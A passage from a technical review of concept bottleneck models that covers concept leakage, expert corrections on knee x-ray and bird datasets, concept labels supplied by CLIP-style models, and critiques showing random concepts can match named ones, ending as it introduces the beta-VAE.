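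It is also unclear whether the penalty works for the intended reason. When Galliamov and colleagues tracked mutual information during training, the concepts in ordinary bottlenecks sometimes retained less information about the images than those in the penalised models. They suggest that ordinary models compress too indiscriminately and lose useful information along with the rest. If they are right, limiting $I(X;C)$ cannot by itself explain the gains. Results across six values of β were also inconclusive.

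### Whether the unit uses the right evidence

The measures and remedies so far concern only a unit's output, not how the network computes it. Suppose a network recognises crows by their beaks and then outputs exactly 3 on the "black wings" unit for every crow. The output matches the target, so the minimal model's penalty is zero and the unit does not leak. But the unit would also output 3 for a crow with white wings. A bottleneck labelled the blue jays with yellow crowns as blue-crowned, which suggests that real models make this kind of mistake.

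Margeloiu and colleagues checked whether concept units use the right part of the image with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an output. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, gradually changes a baseline image into the real one and adds up each pixel's effect on the output along the way. In the examples they show, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour", even though the models had predicted these concepts correctly. Independent training removes the units' incentive to leak extra information, but it gave the same result as joint training.

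These maps are suggestive, but there are only a few, and Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. A map may also be broad simply because the network uses the bird's outline to locate the wing. Replacing the wing and checking whether the prediction changes, as with the blue jays' crowns, is a more direct test.

Giving each unit only the relevant part of the image limits the evidence it can use. If the "wing colour" unit receives only the pixels around the wing, it cannot use the beak. But wing markings can also identify a species, so the unit may still predict the species' usual colour, and it may still leak information beyond its concept. Training images in which attributes vary independently of species would address the problem more directly, but such images are hard to find for real birds.

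Prototype-based networks can make the evidence easier to inspect because they compare patches of an image with stored examples. If a "black wings" unit becomes active only when some patch resembles a stored picture, a person can look at both and notice if the stored picture shows a tail instead of a wing. This check has limits, because the network computes similarity in a hidden layer, where the activations for one patch can depend on much of the surrounding image. Two patches can also count as similar because of a texture or background that the person would not notice.

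## Correcting a model's concepts, and whether people can use them

If a radiologist sees that a concept bottleneck model has missed a bone spur, she can overwrite the model's value for that concept and let the model recompute the grade. This correction, called a concept intervention, is the main practical reason to accept a bottleneck. The standard test of concept interventions uses a program instead of a person. The program copies the correct value from the dataset's labels, simulating an expert who never makes mistakes.

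### Overwriting one concept

Suppose a simple head computes the knee grade as

$$\text{grade} = 1 + 0.6 \times \text{bone spur} + 0.5 \times \text{narrowing}$$

with both concepts measured in standard deviations from the average. For one x-ray, the encoder predicts −0.5 for bone spur and 1.0 for narrowing, so the grade is 1 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2. The radiologist sees a clear bone spur and replaces −0.5 with 1.5. The head then runs again and gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.4. The encoder does not run again, so narrowing keeps its predicted value, even if a large bone spur makes that value less plausible.

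Correcting a concept changes only the model's state. Koh and colleagues use the example of swelling, which they suppose accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Making a knee swell would not give the patient arthritis, but correcting the model's value for swelling can still make its arthritis grade more accurate.

For the knees, the program can copy the true score because the head receives scores on the same scale. Correcting the sequential and joint bird models is harder because their heads receive raw scores, and only an infinitely high raw score corresponds to a probability of exactly 1. Koh and colleagues therefore set the unit to the 95th percentile of its values on the training images for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no".

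Correcting a concept to "yes" by setting its unit to the 95th percentile of its training scores works less well when the concept is rare. Suppose a unit ranks every bird with black wings above every bird without them. If 10% of the training images show black wings, the 95th percentile is a typical score for a black-winged bird. If only 5% do, it falls on the border between birds with and without black wings, so the correction hardly counts as a "yes". Koh and colleagues kept attributes that occur in as few as 10 of the 200 species (5%), so some of their bird concepts are close to this border.

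Almudévar and colleagues have a more general objection. A label does not determine a single score, because birds with black wings get a range of scores. By Bayes' rule, that range is

$$p(z_j \mid c_j) = \frac{p(c_j \mid z_j)\,p(z_j)}{p(c_j)}$$

where $z_j$ is the unit's score and $c_j$ the label. An ordinary bottleneck gives no easy way to estimate $p(z_j)$, the overall distribution of scores, so the percentile rule is a workaround. Their minimal model avoids the problem because its training pulls each unit towards 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". A correction can then use the value that the head has learned to expect.

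### Simulated corrections on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues ranked the knee concepts by how much correcting each one alone improved the model's grades on a validation set. They then corrected the concepts in that order on every test x-ray. Correcting the first two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

For the birds, they corrected related attributes together, which reduced the 112 attributes to 28 groups. One answer about wing colour, for example, settles "black wings", "red wings" and every other wing colour at once. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups were corrected. The program chose groups at random, so many of the groups it chose were probably irrelevant to the bird in the photograph.

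The simulated expert has an unfair advantage on the bird images because its answers come from species-level labels, and a full set of those answers identifies the species. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on the birds, but only to about 29% on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with concept labels from domain experts. Saralajew and colleagues found that crowdworkers' labels for individual bird photographs identify the species much less reliably than the species-level labels do, so a person who reports only what a photograph shows should help less than the simulation suggests.

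The simulated expert can also make mistakes that a person would not. Koh and colleagues write in their main text that they correct only visible attributes, but according to their appendix, they set the attributes of hidden parts to 0. If a black tern's wings are out of view, "black wings" is therefore marked as absent. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the error rose steadily with the number of corrections, to more than seven times its original level.

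The majority vote causes a different problem for unusual birds. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that the model tends to identify these birds correctly only if it wrongly predicts black underparts. Correcting the concept to match the photograph can therefore make the species prediction wrong. They warn that the same could happen to people from minorities if a dataset used race as a concept.

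The knee simulation is arguably more realistic, because most of the concept values come from a single radiologist's reading, while the grade usually reflects two or more readers. Koh and colleagues take the result as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they say careful human studies would be needed to show this.

### When a true value makes the prediction worse

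The independent knee model had a slightly higher error than the other two bottleneck models before corrections, but the lowest error of the three after corrections to all ten concepts. Its head was the only one trained on the true concept scores that corrections supply.

Suppose an encoder overestimates joint-space narrowing by half a point on every x-ray. A sequential head learns to subtract that half point. If a radiologist then enters the true value, the head still subtracts half a point, so the grade is too low. Koh and colleagues describe this as a shift in the distribution of the head's inputs.

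Leakage makes the problem worse. If the head distinguishes ravens from crows by a small difference in the "black wings" unit, setting that unit to "yes" for both birds removes the difference. On the knee data, corrections slightly raised the error of a joint model with λ = 0.01, which gave little weight to the concept loss. Shin and colleagues found the same on SkinCon for sequential and joint training, whichever concepts they corrected first. Almudévar and colleagues report that the error of ordinary bottlenecks can rise when a program corrects several concepts. Their minimal model with a weak or medium penalty gained the most from corrections. On the AwA2 animal photographs, where every model leaked little, corrections helped them all about equally.

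The head's design also affects how much corrections help. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer head of the knee model with a single linear layer, concept and task accuracy hardly changed, but corrections helped less. They could not explain this. The result was especially puzzling for independent training, where both kinds of head had learned from true concepts. One possible reason is that the grade is not a linear function of the concepts, and errors in the predicted concepts might hide this until corrections remove them.

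Concept accuracy and task accuracy are not enough to predict whether corrections will help. In the joint bird model, passing probabilities to the head instead of raw scores made the uncorrected predictions worse but the corrections more effective. For a model that people expect to correct often, error after corrections is therefore a better measure for comparing training schemes.

### Choosing which concept to ask about

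An expert's time is expensive, so the model should ask about the concepts that matter most for each image. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, give every concept $i$ a score and ask about the one with the highest:

$$\text{score}_i = w_1 U_i + w_2 V_i - w_3 q_i$$

$U_i$ is the entropy of the predicted concept, which is highest when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. $V_i$ measures how much the answer would affect the prediction, and $q_i$ is the cost of asking. The model recomputes the scores after each answer. A small validation set is enough to choose the three weights.

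The formula for $V_i$ has a weakness. If $k$ is the species that the model currently considers most likely, then

$$V_i = \big|\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[p(k \mid c_i = v)\big] - p(k)\,\big|$$

where $v$ is "yes" or "no" with the probabilities the model predicts. Suppose both answers are equally likely and "crow" has a probability of 0.5. A "yes" would raise this to 0.9, and a "no" would lower it to 0.1. The average is still 0.5, so $V_i$ is zero, although the answer would nearly settle the species. In fact, $V_i$ would be zero for any model whose probabilities were fully consistent with each other. It can still be useful in practice, because a real head's output for a half-certain concept is not the average of its outputs for "yes" and "no". In tests on the birds, uncertainty and influence each worked better alone than a fixed order of questions, and the combination worked best.

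One of the rules that Shin and colleagues compare avoids the cancellation by measuring the change for each answer before averaging:

$$s_i = (1 - \hat c_i)\, D_{KL}\big(\hat y_{c_i = 0} \,\|\, \hat y\big) + \hat c_i\, D_{KL}\big(\hat y_{c_i = 1} \,\|\, \hat y\big)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability of the concept, $\hat y$ is the current prediction, and $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ is the prediction after a "yes". If crow and raven are the only two species in the example, the score is 0.37 nats. The head has to run twice for every concept, but a head is usually small, and an expert's time costs far more than the extra computation.

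Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 of the 112 bird attributes to halve the error when they chose attributes at random, but only 12 when they corrected the most uncertain ones first. The advantage was smaller when they corrected attributes in groups (7 groups compared with 11) and on the SkinCon dataset. With a fixed number of corrections for a batch of images, giving more to the difficult images worked better than giving every image the same number.

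Chauhan and colleagues tested their rule on the birds, the knees and a large set of chest x-rays, comparing it with random questions and the best fixed order they could find. They report a gain from five questions of 5–10% over competitive alternatives in the abstract, but 20–25% over any fixed order in the results section, so its size is unclear. For the chest x-rays, they consulted experts and gave each question a difficulty score of 1, 3 or 10, depending on how hard the finding is to recognise. Taking these scores into account gave better predictions for the same total difficulty score.

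The experiments did not involve people, and one example shows why this matters. For one bird, the rule selected the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. The program could supply both because it had the species' labels, but a person with only the photograph could not. A rule that favours uncertain concepts will often choose the ones that are hardest to see. Such a rule makes more sense when the person has another source of information, for example when a doctor can examine the patient.

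### Rehearsing corrections during training

If a model will receive corrections, it can practise with them during training. Concept embedding models already do this in a simple way through RandInt, which inserts true concept labels at random. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, point out that this gives a model no reason to do better as it receives more corrections. In their intervention-aware concept embedding model, each training step simulates a whole series of corrections:

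1. The program corrects each concept with a probability of 25%.
2. It draws a number $T$ of further corrections, from 1 up to a limit that varies between 2 and 6 during training.
3. A small additional network, the policy, chooses these $T$ concepts one after another, and the program corrects each of them.
4. The head predicts the target before and after the $T$ corrections.

The loss has three parts:

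$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{concept}} L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_{\text{roll}} L_{\text{roll}}, \qquad L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{\ell_{\text{before}} + \gamma^{T}\, \ell_{\text{after}}}{1 + \gamma^{T}}$$

$L_{\text{concept}}$ is the usual concept loss, and $\ell_{\text{before}}$ and $\ell_{\text{after}}$ are the cross-entropies of the predictions before and after the corrections. Since γ is 1.1, mistakes made after the corrections count for more than those made before. With six corrections, $\gamma^T$ is about 1.77, so $\ell_{\text{after}}$ has 64% of the weight.

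$L_{\text{roll}}$ trains the policy to imitate the choice of correction that would most raise the probability of the right answer. The program can compute this choice during training because it has all the labels. At test time, the policy can suggest which concept to ask about.

Without corrections, the new model was 78.0% accurate on the birds, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary concept embedding model. After random corrections to about a quarter of the concepts, its accuracy rose by about 10% on the birds and on celebrity faces, and it beat every other model tested. After many corrections, it was more accurate with randomly chosen corrections than the ordinary model was with corrections chosen by a program that already had the right answer.

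These gains do not show that the model relies more on its concepts, because a correction in an embedding model only selects one of the concept's two vectors. The head still receives whatever else that vector contains. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured more leakage in their model than in ordinary bottlenecks or embedding models, and suggest it may be a healthy by-product. That view is reasonable if the goal is accuracy after corrections, but not if a person wants to know why the prediction changed.

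Wrong corrections can test whether a model uses its concepts, because false values should damage its predictions if it does and hardly affect them if it bypasses the concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) scores models by whether each concept has its own group of internal features and whether most of the evidence for the concept lies in that group. Models with higher scores gained more from right corrections and lost more from wrong ones. Debot and Marra report that penalising reliance on the side channel also improves a model's response to corrections.

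A model that responds strongly to corrections is also more vulnerable to bad ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that their training also makes a model respond more strongly to deliberately harmful corrections.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Corrections should help most where the encoder makes the most mistakes. When Koh and colleagues moved each species to a new background, the bottleneck models got about 7% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% on ordinary photographs. However, that test did not include corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* also covers both background changes and corrections, but in separate experiments.

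If a person corrects every concept in an independently trained model, the head receives only the true values, so the background can no longer affect the prediction. This holds only if the person can still recognise the concepts in the unfamiliar images. It also assumes that the concepts relate to the target as they did in training. If another hospital graded knees by different rules, the head would turn correct concepts into the wrong grade.

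### Annotators who are wrong or unsure

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied how well corrections work when the person making them may be unsure. They first simulated doubt by replacing definite answers with probabilities, using chest x-rays and sums of handwritten digits. Even a little doubt made corrections much less useful to models trained only on definite labels. Training with uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

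People's real doubt is hard to convert into numbers. The crowdworkers who first labelled the bird photographs could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The benefit of a correction depended heavily on the probability the researchers assigned to "probably". It also depended on how they spread the remaining probability, for example over every possible beak shape or only over similar ones.

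Collins and colleagues therefore collected probabilities directly. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed each two bird photographs. For all 28 groups of attributes, the participants selected the options they thought plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. This produced 4,984 answers. About half of the photographs were ones the models consistently got wrong.

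The researchers compared participants' confidence with how often they were right, using the average labels for each species as an approximate truth. Most participants did reasonably well, but a few did very badly. The overall result makes them look better than they were, because it includes many rare options, such as purple, that were easy to rate at zero. On average, participants gave unlikely options too little probability and likely options too much. Some of these apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of an unusual bird, since the researchers compared the answers with labels for the species, not the individual photograph.

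Collins and colleagues then gave the answers to trained models as corrections. Some answers changed a wrong species prediction to the right one, but others made a right prediction wrong. This happened even when a program with access to the correct species chose which concept to correct. Models trained on uncertain labels did somewhat better, but the problem remained.

This is the most direct evidence here on how human answers affect a model, but the participants were not bird experts, and they did not see the model's predictions, decide whether to overrule it or see the result. The medical evidence is further from practice because the corrections for knee, chest and skin images all came from existing labels. No clinician corrected a model in any of these experiments, so they do not show whether corrections would improve a clinician's decisions or save time.

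### How many concepts people can handle

A person can correct a concept only after noticing that it is wrong, and noticing gets harder as the number of concepts grows. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied explanations of already trained networks. These explanations often use hundreds or even thousands of concepts. From their studies with people, they concluded that the practical limit is at most 32 concepts, beyond which explanations become much less useful.

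The limit may differ for corrections, which are a different task. If the same limit applies, people could handle the ten knee concepts but not the 112 bird attributes, unless they read the attributes as 28 groups. Rules that choose the next question could help, because the person considers only one concept at a time. But someone who answers only those questions will not notice a concept that the model has predicted confidently but wrongly.

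Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They recommend using only concepts that a network can learn easily. One reason to keep some harder concepts for corrections is that people can help most with concepts that they recognise easily and the network does not.

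## Concept labels supplied by other models

The bottlenecks for knees, birds and skin diseases relied on people to label the concepts. Labelling 112 attributes in 11,788 bird photographs takes about 1.3 million labels, labelling medical concepts requires specialists, and a new task usually needs new labels. Many researchers now use other models for this work. A language model proposes concepts for each class, a vision-language model scores every image against them, and a sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero, predicts the class from the scores.

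### Scoring images against words

Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked language models to list the most important features for recognising each class and the things commonly seen around it. The second question can bring in background features, such as water for a boat. They filtered out long phrases, near-duplicates and concepts too close in meaning to a class name, since "crow" could otherwise become a concept for recognising crows.

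The scores usually come from CLIP or a similar model. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both output vectors of the same length, typically 512 numbers. Its training pulls the vector of each image towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The match between an image $x$ and a phrase $t$ is their cosine similarity:

$$s(x,t) = \frac{f_I(x)\cdot f_T(t)}{\|f_I(x)\|\,\|f_T(t)\|}$$

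If the vector for a photograph is (0.6, 0.8), the phrase "black wings" at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and "red wings" at (1, 0) scores 0.6. Tapli and colleagues subtract the average score over the training images from each score and divide by the standard deviation. A high result means that the words fit the image better than usual, but the concept may still be absent.

### Three ways to train the concept layer

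Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2022, start from a finished image network and keep it frozen. They find a direction in its activations for each concept, using a separate collection of labelled images. One such collection is Broden, which Bau and colleagues built to test individual units. If the network is CLIP's own image network, the text vector of a concept can serve as its direction, so no labelled images are needed. With the concept directions as the rows of a matrix $W_C$, the last step fits a sparse linear head $W_F$:

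$$\min_{W_F} \sum_i L_Y\big(W_F W_C f(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \alpha\Big(\rho\,\|W_F\|_1 + (1-\rho)\,\|W_F\|_2^2\Big)$$

The first penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many weights to exactly zero. α sets the strength of both penalties, and ρ sets the balance between them.

Label-free concept bottleneck models, from Oikarinen and colleagues in 2023, learn $W_C$ from the task's own images. For each concept $j$, let $q_j$ be the list of the unit's outputs over the training images and $p_j$ the list of CLIP's scores, both centred on zero. The loss is

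$$L = -\sum_j \frac{q_j^3 \cdot p_j^3}{\|q_j^3\|\,\|p_j^3\|}$$

where the cubes apply to each number separately. Cubing makes the strongest matches count most, because a score five times as large as another becomes 125 times as large.

VLG-CBM, which Srivastava, Yan and Weng introduced in 2024, replaces CLIP's scores with an object detector, Grounding DINO. It labels a concept as present if the detector finds a part of the image that matches the concept's description. This helps exclude concepts that nobody could see in a photograph, such as what a bird eats. Tapli and colleagues point out that it also excludes contextual and abstract concepts that may matter for the task.

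*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) compares the three methods on CLIP's ResNet-50 image network. The linear probe classifies images directly from the network's output, without using concepts. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.8% | 70.1% | 72.1% |
| Post-hoc | 84.5% | 56.0% | 63.6% |
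| Label-free | 86.4% | 65.1% | 62.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 66.5% | 66.0% |

The gap to the probe is small with ten classes and larger on the harder tasks.

### Random concepts can be nearly as accurate

Suppose an image network outputs two numbers, $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$. Two "concepts" with random weights might be $c_1 = a_1 + 2a_2 = 5$ and $c_2 = 3a_1 - a_2 = 8$. Neither concept means anything, but the original numbers can be recovered from them, since $a_1 = (c_1 + 2c_2)/7$ and $a_2 = (3c_1 - c_2)/7$. Any linear classifier of the original numbers can therefore be rewritten as a linear classifier of the random concepts.

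Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, extend this argument to real networks, whose activations often vary in far fewer directions than they have numbers. If the activations lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace with basis $U$, and a random matrix $P$ produces at least $m$ concepts $c = Pa$, then

$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}c$$

where † marks the pseudo-inverse, which here undoes the projection. The head can thus recover everything the original classifier used, without any help from the concepts' names.

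Their experiments on CIFAR-100 support this. Accuracy rose with the number of random concepts, and post-hoc, label-free and VLG-CBM models with named concepts only slightly outperformed random ones of the same size. On ImageNet100, the 100-class dataset where Tapli and colleagues got over 85% accuracy with random strings of letters, terms from Roman law such as "jurisprudentes" did equally well. Accuracy therefore can't show whether the units in a model with sensible concepts match their names.

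Tapli and colleagues address this by adding a nonlinear step inside the concept encoder, so that it no longer merges with the head into a single linear layer. This lowered accuracy with random strings on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, to about 60%, which is still well above the 1% expected from guessing. The nonlinear step makes accuracy depend more on the concept set, but it cannot guarantee that the concepts mean what their names suggest. CLIP-style scores are projections of an image vector, so an encoder that predicted enough of them perfectly could again reveal the whole vector.

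The nonlinear step also lowers accuracy. To recover some of it, Tapli and colleagues train the head to match a linear probe's outputs as well as the true labels. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5% on ImageNet100 and from 33.6% to 35.4% on Places365, while the probe itself reached 91.3% and 47.3%. The gap shrank with stronger components, and the best pairing of image network and vision-language model reached 96.1% on ImageNet100, compared with 96.6% for its probe.

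Tapli and colleagues also propose a check to run before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest-scoring concepts, convert the scores to probabilities $p_j$ that add up to 1, and compute the entropy $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$. The entropy is low when a few concepts score much higher than the rest, and reaches $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ when all score the same. On ImageNet100, it averaged 3.66 for concepts from a language model, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was much narrower on the bird dataset, with 4.31 for the human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. They therefore warn against using a single threshold for all cases.

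### Limiting the concepts behind each decision

Srivastava and colleagues answer the random-concept objection with a cap. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of nonzero weights per class in the head:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \big|\{\,j : (W_F)_{kj} \neq 0\,\}\big|$$

Here $M$ is the number of classes. A head for 200 bird species with 1,000 nonzero weights has an NEC of 5. Random concepts work because the head can combine many of them to rebuild the activations. Five random directions usually capture little of a vector with hundreds of numbers, but five relevant concepts may be enough to recognise a class. Five concepts are also few enough for a person to read.

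Shi and colleagues compared models under a cap of five, again with CLIP's ResNet-50. LaBo and LM4CV are two other bottlenecks that use concepts from language models, and MM-CBM is Shi and colleagues' own model.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM4CV | 53.7% | 14.6% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 44.8% | 42.0% | 24.3% |
| Label-free | 84.1% | 56.5% | 31.4% | 52.9% |
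| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 65.7% | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| MM-CBM | 88.7% | 66.3% | 58.8% | 70.5% |

Models that looked similar without the cap perform differently with it. With the cap, the label-free model's accuracy on the birds is about half the figure in Gong and colleagues' comparison, while VLG-CBM loses much less. However, comparisons between papers are rough because training details and image networks differ.

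Shi and colleagues' abstract reports an average improvement of 23.28 points over existing methods, which is the margin over the mean of the four other models. The margin over VLG-CBM is 2.48 points and comes almost entirely from ImageNet. Their cap on concepts is also looser, because MM-CBM has no fixed weights for each class. It computes one concept vector from the image and one from the class name, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the five largest products. It can therefore use different sets of five concepts for two photographs of the same species.

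Even a strict cap doesn't guarantee that the five units match their names. Shi and colleagues label concepts by running an object detector on each training image, but the detector searches only for concepts that the language model listed for the image's true class. In their main experiments, they label every other concept as absent. If the language model lists "hooked beak" for hawks but not for parrots, every parrot is labelled as having no hooked beak. The unit then has to learn something about the class itself, much as in the hand-labelled bird dataset, where every bird of a species had the same attributes.

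### Checking whether units match their names

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the names directly on Elements, a set of synthetic images in which the true shape, colour and texture of every object are known. The models sorted single objects into 36 classes, such as "red striped square". For each model, they compared two heads on the same concept layer. They trained one on the layer's outputs in the usual way. The other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, so it could work only if the units represented the concepts they were named for.

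| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned head | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, images of abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP (label-free) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (label-free) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

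The learned heads were nearly perfect whatever the units represented. With VLG-CBM, the correct rule did barely better than guessing, which would give about 3%. The same model's concept accuracy of 85% is misleading because any one object lacks most of the possible shapes, colours and textures, so a unit that nearly always predicts that its concept is absent will often be right. Grounding DINO in fact rarely detected the concepts. It learned from natural photographs, but these images show geometric shapes on a white background, so the test probably exaggerates how badly it would do on real birds.

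Training on abstract patterns failed for a different reason. The labels were correct, but stripes in a pattern look different from stripes on a small square. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a result from the theory of domain adaptation, which bounds the concept error on the task images:

$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \text{further terms}$$

Here $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the error on the separate labelled images and $d$ measures how different the two collections are. The other terms cover sample size and whether one rule could fit both collections. The estimate of $d$ is $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the collections apart. Guessing gives $\epsilon = 0.5$ and so $d = 0$, while an error rate of 5% gives $d = 1.8$. Across pairs of four synthetic image collections, this estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the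 actual concept errors. It is practical because it needs no concept labels for the task, but four synthetic collections are a small test.

For labels from other models, the main danger is systematic error. If a model reports "boat" whenever it detects water, the "boat" unit learns to detect water. Writing $\tilde c$ for the supplied label and $c^*$ for the true one, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that training on the supplied labels also minimises the loss on the true labels if

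$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x))\, f(x)\big] = 0$$

This holds when the errors average out to zero along every direction of the activations. They present the 25% random errors as an example, but random flips do not strictly meet the condition, because a true "yes" can only become a "no". The flips move the ideal outputs from 1 and 0 to 0.75 and 0.25, so every answer stays on the correct side of 0.5, which is enough to explain the 98%.

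### Finding features first and naming them later

A language model given only the class names may propose concepts that the image network cannot detect. Gong and colleagues therefore start with features the network already represents, using a sparse autoencoder to find those that recur in CLIP's image vectors. A multimodal model describes the images that activate each feature most, and a language model turns the descriptions into candidate concepts. The language model also scores the candidates, favouring those that are visible, distinctive and not about the background. The method then selects concepts one at a time, always adding the one whose text vector most improves the reconstruction of the image vectors.

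The final model writes each image vector $I$ as a sum of a few concept vectors $c_j$ and a remainder ε:

$$I = \sum_j w_j c_j + \epsilon$$

It discards the remainder and classifies the sum. The weights $w_j$ are the concept scores. With a larger CLIP network, accuracy averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for the linear probe. On the three datasets in the first table, it averaged 76.88%, compared with 77.01% for the linear probe.

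These gaps are among the smallest for any concept bottleneck, but the random-concept argument applies especially strongly here. The method chooses concepts because they rebuild the image vector, and a well-rebuilt vector gives accurate predictions whatever the names mean. Gong and colleagues have other evidence for the names. The same selection method was less accurate with a general vocabulary from the WordNet dictionary, and 39 volunteers mostly agreed that the concepts were visible in the images. Neither result shows that a unit responds to the feature in its name.

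Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, aim for fewer concepts. Their method also begins with a sparse autoencoder, and it uses an opaque classifier as a teacher. In each round, it fits the teacher's outputs as well as it can from the concepts chosen so far. $R$ is the part that remains unexplained. On the images with the largest remainders, the method finds regions that matter to the teacher but not yet to the bottleneck, and shortlists features active there. It adds the feature with the highest score

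$$s_j = \frac{\|c_j^{T}R\|}{\|c_j\|}$$

where $c_j$ lists feature $j$'s activations over all images. A feature scores highly if it varies in step with what the bottleneck still gets wrong.

The final training step keeps only the first $l$ concepts, with $l$ drawn at random each time, so the model learns to predict from any number of them. It can then stop early on easy images. The model reached 90% confidence on one gorilla image with two concepts, while it needed 14 to reach 95% on a polar bear image.

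Across six image datasets, AnyBottle used 145 concepts on average and came within 0.4 points of its teacher's accuracy. Choosing concepts at random required 231 and left a gap of 2.1 points. The method also works on text. In classifying news topics, about 94 concepts gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear classifier on 31,477 autoencoder features. Skin lesions were harder to classify, and the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy.

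A shorter list of concepts is easier to check, but its length doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. On a ten-class task, a classifier's class scores are only ten numbers, so a few dozen units could mostly track classes. Similarity among the images that activate a concept most strongly is better evidence. On this measure, AnyBottle scored higher than four other methods in 22 of 24 comparisons. An automated agent names the concepts as the last step, and it can edit images to test what a feature responds to. Stammer and colleagues say that people should still verify the names, and they acknowledge that the bottleneck will reproduce any shortcut the teacher relies on.

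### Captions as the bottleneck

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with captions. A multimodal model writes several captions for each image, a filter removes class names and broader category terms, and a separate text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. The concepts are phrases whose removal from a caption lowers the score of the correct class. Accuracy was 76.9% on the bird dataset, 81.1% on CIFAR-100 and 73.9% on ImageNet.

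Information about the class may still leak through the captions, although Cagliyan and colleagues call the design free of leakage by construction. The classifier never receives pixels, and the task loss cannot influence the captions. But the multimodal model may recognise a crow and then describe a typical crow, including features that the photograph doesn't show. Deleting the word "crow" would leave those features in the caption.

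The researchers tested whether people could correct the model by adding one phrase to every caption in the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers, from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds. However, the added phrase was always the top-ranked concept of the image's true class. It ranked first because it strongly raised that class's score in training, and nobody checked whether it described the image. Part of the gain may therefore come from the phrase hinting at the correct class. Adding the top-ranked phrase of a wrong class would show how much such hints affect the classifier's predictions.

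In a similar test, Shi and colleagues strengthened the units of all concepts that their labels marked as present in a test image. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on birds. As a control, they shuffled which units received the boost, and accuracy fell to 81.1% and 53.5%, so the gain depended on boosting the right units. But if they labelled the test images in the same way as the training images, the detector had searched only for concepts of the true class, and these corrections also contained a hint about the class. It would be fairer to test both models with concepts that someone chose from the photograph without knowing the class.

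## Learning separate factors without concept labels

Most of the methods described so far need a list of concepts from people or other models. A more ambitious goal is for the network to find the concepts itself. The differences between photographs of birds come from a few factors in the scene, such as the bird's size, its colour and the light. If a training penalty made each hidden unit track one of these factors, a person would only have to look at the units and name them. A representation with a separate part for each factor is called disentangled.

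### A penalty on information

The best-known method is the β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained to compress images and rebuild them. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the image from $z$. For each unit, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the unit's value is a random draw from that normal distribution. The loss is

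$$L = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[-\log p(x \mid z)\big] + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

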